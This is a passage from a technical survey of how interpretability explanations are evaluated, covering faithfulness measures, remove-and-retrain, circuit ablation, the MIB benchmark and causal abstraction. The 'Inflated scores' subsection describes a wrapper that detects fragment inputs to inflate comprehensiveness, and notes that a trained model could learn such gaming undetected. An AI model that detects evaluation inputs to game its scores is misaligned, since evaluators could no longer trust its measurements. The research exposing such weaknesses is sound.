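Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such conflicts. Researchers might disagree about what faithfulness is, they might measure the same quantity with different errors, or they might share a general idea of faithfulness but fill in its details differently. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the third. All the measures they examine evaluate an explanation by comparing the model's score on the original input with its scores on altered ones, but the measures are based on different interpretations of what the explanation means.

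An attribution can be interpreted in several ways. Scores of 12, 3, 2 and 1 for four features could be predictions of how far the model's score falls when each feature is removed, a ranking of the features, or a way of choosing the top two. Each measure assumes one of these interpretations.

Shanklin and colleagues put the three choices behind a measure, listed in the previous section, into one formula and rewrite eight published measures in that form:

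$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

The altered inputs $\omega$ are drawn from the distribution $\nu$. The rule $\ell$ grades the model's response to each one given the explanation $e$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades. Comprehensiveness uses one altered input, the text without the highlighted words, and the grade is the drop in the model's score. Infidelity uses many altered inputs, grades each by the squared error of the output change predicted from the explanation, and averages the grades.

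The rule for combining results can matter as much as the others. Faithfulness correlation, one of the eight measures, is the correlation between predicted and observed changes over many removals. If we multiply all of A's scores by ten, its correlation over single removals stays at 1, but its infidelity rises from 0 to about 3,200. Ignoring scale in this way is appropriate if the scores are meant only to be proportional to the effects, but too lenient if they are meant to equal the effects.

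### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply this analysis to the credit-refusal notices mentioned earlier. Researchers at Wells Fargo designed the bank's procedure for choosing the reasons. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then uses a form of the Shapley value to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure chooses the notice that scores best on a variant of faithfulness correlation.

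The reasons given for a credit decision can depend on the reference profile the applicant is compared with. Suppose risk rises by 0.1 for every percentage point of available credit an applicant uses and falls by 0.5 for every year of credit history. An applicant uses 60% of her credit and has three years of history. Relative to a borderline applicant who uses 50% and has six years, her credit use adds 1.0 to her risk and her shorter history adds 1.5, so history is the main reason. Relative to an excellent applicant who uses 10% and has eight years, they add 5.0 and 2.5, so credit use is the main reason.

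Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the approval line suits this setting, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and the applicant needs to know where she fell short. The official interpretation of the rules gives comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score as one example, but it also allows comparison with the average of all applicants, so the rules support this choice without requiring it. Wells Fargo's procedure permits a reference near the approval line, but the researchers' illustration used a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

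The setting leaves open how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives each of the first two factors 2, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

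Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. The law requires accurate reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking still has to justify it.

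### Inputs the model was not trained on

Even with the right measure, removing inputs usually violates the validity condition from the previous section. For example, a review with 80% of its words deleted is unlike anything in the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed how large the distortion can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They took an image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68% and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

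Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, then replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. It trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the explanation method scores. Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a deliberately bad ranking that put the twelve useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held steady until all twelve useless features had been removed, as it should.

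On three large image datasets, three common methods, including plain gradients, did no better than a random ranking of pixels and often did worse. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues object in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) that the retrained model is no longer the one researchers wanted to explain. Suppose a classifier relies on the word "great", and every review that contains it also ends with "five stars". A heat map that highlights "great" is correct, but a network retrained without that word will learn to use "five stars" and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original and that redundancy among inputs can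 hide their importance. They reply that if accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model, and that repeating the test at several levels of removal should reveal redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy. But a fall in accuracy mainly shows that the removed inputs carried information about the label that the remaining inputs lacked, and the original model may have ignored that information.

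*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring a heat map usually improves its ROAR score. Blurring doesn't use the model, so by a basic result of information theory it cannot add information about the model. Across 81 combinations of dataset, method and share of pixels removed, blurring improved the score in 76, and a similar filter improved it in 74. With ROAD, a variant of ROAR that was meant to remove some of its biases, the counts were 78 and 76.

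They also prove that a map with no information about the model can beat one that describes it exactly. Suppose each image has two random black-or-white pixels, and the label is the colour of the first. An accurate map points to whichever pixel the model treats as important. If that is the second pixel, the test removes it, and a new network can predict the label perfectly from the first. A map that always points to the first pixel removes the label information every time, so it gets the best possible score whatever the model does.

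Much of the bias comes from the shape of the removed area. A model retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels erased still reached 71% accuracy, because it could infer most of what a missing pixel showed from the pixels around it. When the same area was erased as one random rectangle, accuracy was 28%. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two best methods in their test seemed to remove whole objects, but did not know why this helped. Some of those methods' success may therefore reflect the shape of their attribution maps more than the maps' accuracy.

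*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) proposes another remedy, which is to add randomly masked copies of each example to the original training data so that the model learns from inputs with gaps. This has to be done during training, so it doesn't help with a model that already exists.

### Comparison with random words

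Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model alone and change the standard of comparison. They keep the top 20% of a text's words according to some explanation and measure how much of the model's prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(x^{R}) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

$s(\varnothing)$ is the score for an empty input. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left and 0.50 with nothing left. The two words therefore keep 0.22 of the 0.28 gain over the empty input, a retention of 79%. They then measure retention for 50 random sets of the same number of words. If the explanation retains more than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. Random highlighting would win about half the time. Because the random sets leave equally mutilated text,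 much of the effect of the distortion should cancel out in the comparison.

Basu and Chakraborty also removed words in two ways. They either deleted the words or filled the gaps with stretches of text from other examples, so that the input kept its length and looked more natural. Before filling the gaps, they filtered out words that give away the label. They tested seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using attention weights and gradients as the explanations.

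For Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% when other text filled the gaps, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Changing only the removal method took attention from strongly faithful to worse than chance. Gradients scored about 83% either way on that task, so the removal method also determines whether attention or gradients look better.

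This gap was an outlier. On the short-text tasks, the median difference between the two ways of removing words was 1.7 points, and deletion gave the higher figure in two thirds of cases. On long film reviews, filling the gaps gave the higher figure for most models, perhaps because deleting most of a long review damages it more. Llama 3.2 rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with filled gaps. Because the two methods disagree, the random baseline must not cancel every distortion. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence. On the sentence task, for example, attention scored about 77% with both methods for Qwen 2.5.

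Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation had win rates below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call anti-faithful. That label is harsh for many of them, since only two were below 40% and three were within 1.5 points of chance. But an explanation can still fail badly on an individual input. For the "gorgeous, witty, seductive" review, the gradients of one Llama model put the most weight on the word "a", and the explanation lost to every random set. A benchmark without a random baseline could not detect such a failure.

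### Inflated scores

A score that is useful for checking explanations can still be a poor goal to optimise. Hsia and colleagues greatly raised comprehensiveness without improving any explanation. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that first detects the kind of input, which is easy because fragments of text look different from whole texts. The program passes ordinary texts to the original classifier. If the input contains only the highlighted words, it reports complete confidence in the corresponding answer, and if those words are missing, it reports none.

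A classifier might be 70% sure that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% sure once the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence, here 0.3. The wrapper reports 0% for the shortened review, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. Across a set of film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's accuracy on whole reviews. It raised the score for randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME, the best of the genuine methods, had achieved without the wrapper.

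Sufficiency improved much less, because the classifier was already 86% confident on average when given only the highlighted words. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness combines the two measures. The original score $s(x)$ cancels, leaving $s(x^{R}) - s(x^{\setminus R})$, which cannot exceed 1. On film reviews, the wrapper raised the average of this difference from 0.14 to 0.78.

The wrapper clearly does not improve explanations, and no honest developer would use it. But a model trained to score well on these measures could learn a milder version of the same trick, and the scores would not reveal it. Hsia and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They argue that a benchmark exists to be optimised, so it should reward only changes that make explanations better.

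Training the grading model on masked text does not remove the weakness. EVAL-X, another benchmark, grades highlighted words with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. It is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues beat it without examining how the classifier used the words in a review. They took the classifier's answer and highlighted the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. With ten such words per review, the grading model was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to avoid detection.

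Keeping the model fixed and comparing only explanations would rule out the wrapper, but not the trick that defeated EVAL-X or the blurred heat maps that score well under retraining, since both leave the original model unchanged.

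## Testing circuits: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers test a circuit much as they test a heat map, by removing parts and measuring how the output changes. With a circuit, they remove parts of the network rather than parts of the prompt, so the prompt stays intact. But the removal also changes how the rest of the network behaves, which can hide what the removed parts were doing.

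The indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads in seven groups, three of which carry out the main steps. In the store sentence, duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here John) move that information to the final "to", where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The three name movers attend instead to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

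### Three criteria

To run a circuit $C$ on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over their reference prompts. They left all the MLPs running, so the test concerns attention heads only. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference of what remains, and $F(M)$ that of the whole model, which is 3.56. The circuit is faithful if this gap is small:

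$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The 26-head circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, a gap of 13%, so the circuit recovers 87% of it. This shows only behavioural faithfulness, and several different circuits may score equally well.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical chains of components, either of which is enough to do the task. A circuit containing one chain is perfectly faithful, but it describes only half of the mechanism. They therefore require completeness, which means that for every subset $K$ of the circuit this score should be small:

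$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In words, if an experimenter removes the same parts from the circuit and from the whole model, the two should still perform alike. Minimality rules out padding. For every part $v$ of the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other parts for which this score is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is needed because a part with a spare looks idle until the spare is gone too.

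Suppose a model has two chains, A and B, and a head, D. Either chain alone gives a logit difference of 3, both together also give 3, and D has no effect. Three candidate circuits then score as follows.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Worst incompleteness | Minimality score of the least useful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are faithful. Only the completeness test exposes the circuit that lacks B, because removing A leaves that circuit with nothing while the model still scores 3. The idle head D is caught only by the minimality test, without which the whole model would count as a perfect circuit. Minimality isn't enough by itself either, since a circuit could reproduce only a tenth of the behaviour with every part contributing.

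Completeness formally includes faithfulness, as the case where $K$ is empty. It also tests necessity, because when $K$ is the whole circuit, the score is small only if removing the circuit leaves the model performing about as badly as removing every head. Checking every $K$ is impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small scores. They then built $K$ one node at a time, choosing whichever made the score worst, and reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. On minimality, they found that every part of the circuit had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some $K$, though the effect was small for some heads.

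Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit that left out, among others, the backup and negative name movers described below. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, even though it was the less detailed explanation. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the worst-case search, the hardest test of completeness.

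### When other parts take over

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the correct name to the output. The researchers added the eight with the largest effect to the circuit as backup name movers. Only four of these closely resemble the ordinary name movers, and two attend to both names equally.

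Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same thing with their own prompts and found a slightly larger effect, a fall of 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the three name movers and the eight backups together had an effect 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Single ablations therefore understate what these heads do. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and its removal leads other heads to supply 1.8, the experimenter measures an effect of 0.2 and concludes that the head hardly matters.

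Backups can even reverse a ranking of heads. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, patched in activations from prompts with a different answer and measured an effect of 0.74 for the backups and only 0.14 for the name movers. They compare this to a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no difference. The usual solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did the equivalent by keeping some later heads at their original values while patching earlier ones, and averaging over many choices of which heads to keep and which to patch. The name movers then scored 1.16 and the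 backups 0.60.

Models other than GPT-2 small also compensate for ablated components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer during factual recall causes another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for many late-layer heads across model sizes and families, though the repair was usually incomplete.

It is less clear why a network would have this property. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage spare capacity. *The Hydra Effect* calls the behaviour surprising because it protects a model from damage that never occurs in use.

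Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that no repair takes place at all. They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers, so that an upstream component has one activation for each prompt. A dose $\lambda = 1$ leaves the component at its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it sits midway between the two values and carries no information about the answer, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the opposite prompt. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer then follows a straight line:

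$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the upstream signal, and $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly $r$ responds to that signal. Suppose $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. In the normal model the later component contributes −1, which works against the right answer. It contributes +1 when the upstream signal is removed and +3 when the signal points the wrong way. The component follows the same rule in all three cases. It opposes the upstream signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. An experimenter who tried only one ablation would think the component had switched on to repair the damage.

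Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two new ones, with a median error of 9% of each component's range of response. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The line holds only between doses of 1 and −1, and three of the ten heads did not fit it, so the account probably isn't complete. It still allows for a truly dormant backup. If $\mathrm{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, the component contributes nothing in the normal model and 2 when the signal is gone.

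A dormant backup is hard to find by any measurement on the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that it can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a head with no role at all. Their method ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. If we pick one documented backup and one other head at random, this ranking puts the backup higher 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead of the name movers, the figure was 40%, slightly worse than guessing. Adding the heads the method found to an incomplete circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. However, the analyst has to supply the main heads, so the method can extend a circuit but can't find one from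 scratch.

### Six choices behind one score

Even a simple faithfulness score depends on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices involved in the ablation and found that seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of them. They then rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit while varying three of these choices.

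| Choice | Options | Effect on the indirect object circuit's score |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons or features | Not varied (heads and MLPs) |
| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Much higher for edges than for nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise or another prompt's activation | Lower for another prompt's activation than for the mean |
| Token positions | Every position or only specified ones | Lower for every position |
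| Direction | Damage a normal run or restore a damaged one | Not varied (damage a normal run) |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Not varied (everything outside it) |

Ablating a node changes a head's output for every later component that reads it. Ablating an edge is more precise because it changes only what one later component receives from one earlier one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified token positions, the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

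A score above 100% means the circuit alone gives the right name a wider margin over the wrong one than the whole model does. This can happen if some of the ablated parts pushed the model's output towards the wrong name. A circuit at 130% is therefore as far from the model's behaviour as one at 70%, even though the higher score may look better.

Replacing an activation with its value from another prompt, which Miller and colleagues call resample ablation, gave systematically lower scores than replacing it with the mean. The difference was statistically clear for nodes but not for edges. Resampling is activation patching used for removal, but it also brings in information from the other prompt, which using the mean mostly avoids. They tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the level expected from guessing.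 Resampling from prompts about athletes in other sports gave 0%, because the activations from those prompts always pointed to a wrong answer.

The conclusion a test supports depends on whether it ablates or restores activations, and on which components it changes. If the circuit is correct, ablating it in a normal run should destroy the behaviour, while ablating everything else should preserve it. In a run on a contrasting prompt, restoring the circuit's activations from the normal run should bring the behaviour back. Restoring the circuit is a weaker test than ablating everything else, because the restored information can also travel through connections outside the circuit. When everything else is ablated, information about the original prompt can only pass through the circuit.

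The scores also depended on details that researchers rarely discuss. They rose steadily with the number of reference prompts used to compute the mean (Wang and colleagues used about seven per template), and they were higher when the sentence opened with "John and Mary" than with "Mary and John". Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing for each prompt first and then averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 1 and the circuit's are 4 and 2, both averages are 3, so the first method gives 100%. The second method gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%.

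In this example the circuit matches the model on average but not on either prompt, and Miller and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the real circuit. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues suggest judging an explanation on its worst cases as well as its average.

Other circuits were just as sensitive to the ablation method. One study used node ablation with resampling to test a circuit that predicts the next variable name in Python documentation. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit looked better under edge ablation with the mean, but worse under edge ablation with resampling. The original researchers might have trusted their circuit more or less had they used a different method, and no method is obviously correct.

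### The ablation helps define the task

Researchers can compare ablations by checking which one finds a circuit they already know. Tracr makes this possible by compiling a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly what the network computes. One of these programs, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

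The compiled network has two layers with one head in each, but it doesn't use the first layer's head or the second layer's MLP. The input connects directly to the second layer's head, which takes only each token's position from that connection. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation.

Under zero ablation, the experimenter replaces what the connection carries with zeros. The head loses the token positions and the network gives wrong answers, so the connection is part of the circuit. Under resample ablation, the experimenter instead uses what the connection carries for another input of the same length, such as z, w, w, y, x. Both inputs give the head the same positions, so the output doesn't change, and the correct circuit under this ablation leaves the connection out.

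Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this network to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods used or approximated resampling, but they scored them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three fell short. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and scored all three against the circuit that resampling requires. All three recovered it perfectly, so their apparent failure came largely from the mismatch between the ablation they used and the one that defined the reference circuit.

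Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself define an optimal circuit, because the ablation determines part of the task. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found with zero ablation would include the components that make the model predict a name at all. Mean ablation over sentences with other names leaves that behavior in place, so the circuit covers only the choice between Mary and John. Both methods are valid, but readers can learn little from a circuit's score without knowing which one the experimenter used.

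This accounts for only some of the variation. If a circuit consists of edges at particular positions, the test should ablate edges at those positions, as Miller and colleagues say. The number of reference prompts and the order of averaging don't obviously correspond to different tasks, so their effects on the score look more like ordinary fragility.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, explain much of the variation between prompts. They measure a behaviour $Q$ as the change in the model's preference when the prompt changes from a contrasting version to the original. For example, "The books on the table" becomes "The book on the table", and $Q$ is the shift in probability from plural verbs to singular ones. A circuit's error on one prompt is

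$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

On one prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges had an error of 0.267. Adding edges, which should make the circuit more like the model, raised the error to about 80.

The cause is usually a denominator near zero. If the model's shift is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.4, the error is 0.2. If the model's shift is 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.081, the error is 80, although the gap between circuit and model is smaller, at 0.08 instead of 0.1. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by removing the division. The largest errors tended to occur on prompts where the model's shift was tiny, but the undivided gap tended to be smaller on those prompts.

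They also ruled out the explanation that the errors vary because a circuit found by averaging over many prompts fits some of them badly. The errors still varied greatly when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. Part of the remaining variation comes from how strongly the model reacts to each prompt. A few important edges account for most of the increase in a strong reaction, while the many minor edges change little. The minor edges therefore make up a larger share of the total when the reaction is weak, and a circuit with the same number of edges misses more of it. The pattern held for three tasks in two small models.

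Wu and colleagues consider the variation largely benign, and they advise against comparing errors between prompts. To track how a circuit improves with size, they suggest taking, for each size, the largest error at that size or any larger one, so that a low error that occurs by chance, such as 0.267, doesn't count as success. Wang and colleagues' order of averaging also helps, since the average logit difference of 3.56 is far from zero.

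The near-zero denominator probably explains Miller and colleagues' scores of tens of thousands of percent. It seems a weaker explanation for the spread among ordinary indirect object prompts, where GPT-2 small is rarely close to undecided. It also doesn't explain Wu and colleagues' finding that rewording prompts can change which circuit the search finds.

### The MIB benchmark

Because papers make these choices differently, their scores aren't comparable. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, fixes most of the choices. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules and the results of an open competition. The circuit track covers the indirect object task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It includes only pairs of model and task in which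 the model is at least 75% accurate. Each prompt is paired with a fixed second prompt that has a different answer, and the benchmark replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the second prompt. Part of the test data is private.

Faithfulness at each size is the logit difference that the circuit recovers, on a scale where ablating everything gives 0 and the full model gives 1. Entrants supply circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and the benchmark summarises them in two ways:

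$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Here $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the network. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rises with the circuit's performance, even above the full model's. CMD, the circuit-model distance, rises as the circuit departs from the model in either direction, so 0 is best. CMD is better for judging whether a circuit explains what the model does.

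Most entries build on edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate every edge's patching effect at once instead of running a separate experiment for each edge. EAP-IG is a slower version that averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. The following are CMD scores on the private data.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Llama 3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Simple multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
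|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP with mean values | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP with partner prompts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG with partner prompts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Filtering out unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

On the indirect object task and arithmetic, the best circuits are almost indistinguishable from the model by this measure, but the science questions are harder. EAP does worse in every column when it ablates with mean values than with partner prompts, probably in part because the benchmark ablates with partner prompts, and a method does best when it searches with the same ablation used to evaluate it. The method in the last row repeated the scoring on resampled data and dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign. This helped a little on GPT-2 small but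 did badly on the simple multiple-choice questions, for which the benchmark supplies only 110 training examples.

The best CPR on GPT-2 small's indirect object task was 2.43, from an entry that averaged the scores of four methods. Averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits behind that score favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. The same entry had a CMD of 0.03. Circuits with that CMD can have a CPR of at most 1.03, so winning on each measure took different circuits.

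On the same benchmark, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two, compared with the benchmark's original results. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own method, JuntaLearner, with the circuits released for *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), using the public test data for twelve combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner learns which sets of parts do the most damage when patched together, starting with large sets and shrinking them. The average CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution, which is close to the 1 that empty circuits would get. But Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the model.

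Vaidyanathan and colleagues object to both CPR and CMD because these summaries give a circuit with half the network as much weight as one with 1% of it, and nearly any ranking works at half. In one comparison, the first of two series of circuits recovered the behaviour from the smallest sizes, while the second recovered none of it until about 1% of the network and then overshot. The second series scored better on both CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and CMD. The first scored better, 0.76 against 0.59, on a summary that gives small circuits more weight and no credit for overshooting. On the twelve combinations, Matryoshka attribution led on faithfulness under that same summary, since its circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes.

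They also measure whether a circuit is specific to its task, which neither MIB's scores nor Wang and colleagues' three criteria cover. They patch the circuit's heads in the full model, record the damage to the task, and subtract the average damage to other tasks. JuntaLearner beat Matryoshka attribution on this measure under all three summaries. In separate tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods at disabling the target task in four of five cases. But in three of the five, its score after the subtraction was negative, meaning that removing its heads harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

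## Matching a network to an algorithm, and why many algorithms can match

A circuit identifies the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, but people usually also want to know what steps those parts carry out. Wang and colleagues claimed that their indirect object circuit follows a particular set of steps. Its faithfulness score isn't enough to tell whether they are right, because a circuit that followed other steps could also recover 87% of the logit difference. A more direct test is to write down the proposed algorithm, change one of its steps, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same answer.

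### Swapping one variable

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that Geiger and colleagues designed for such tests. A small network receives four items, each a list of four numbers. It should answer "true" if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, $L$ for whether the first pair matches and $R$ for whether the second pair does, and answers "true" when $L$ and $R$ are equal.

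The researcher assigns each variable a part of the network, for example eight of the sixteen neurons in the first hidden layer for $L$ and the other eight for $R$. The test is an interchange intervention, which runs one input (the base) with one variable set to the value it has on another input (the source).

| Run of the algorithm | $L$ | $R$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: a, a, b, c | equal | different | false |
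| Source: d, e, f, f | different | equal | false |
| Base with $L$ from the source | different | different | true |

The same operation in the network is activation patching, which replaces the values of the eight neurons assigned to $L$ with their values from the source. If the network then outputs "true", it matches the algorithm's prediction. This pair of inputs makes the test demanding because the network outputs "false" for both, so it cannot produce "true" just by copying the source's output.

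Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the two agree. Let $A_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b)$ be the algorithm's answer on base $b$ when $L$ has its value from source $s$, and $N_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b)$ the network's answer when the neurons $H$ have their activations from $s$. Over a set of inputs $X$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[A_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = N_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b)\big]$$

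A hundred inputs already give 10,000 pairs, so researchers usually test a sample. A low score is evidence against the claim that $H$ plays the part of $L$, but what counts as low depends on the task. If $L$ is "equal" for half of the inputs, then half of all random pairs share the same $L$, and the algorithm predicts no change for them. Overwriting neurons that do nothing would never change the answer, so the score would still be about 50%.

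The theory behind the test is causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model is a correct summary of a detailed one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states the definition in terms of an alignment. An alignment sorts the network's activations into one group for each variable of the algorithm, plus a group that corresponds to nothing, and supplies a map $\tau$ that translates each group's activations into a value of its variable. If $\omega$ translates an intervention $I$ on whole groups into the matching intervention on the algorithm, the algorithm abstracts the network when, for every such $I$,

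$$\tau\big(\text{state of the network under } I\big) = \text{state of the algorithm under } \omega(I)$$

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. IIA checks less than this. It compares final answers instead of whole states, and it uses only values that some real input produces. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) add in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that causal abstraction, unlike IIA, requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component.

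### Variables spread over many neurons

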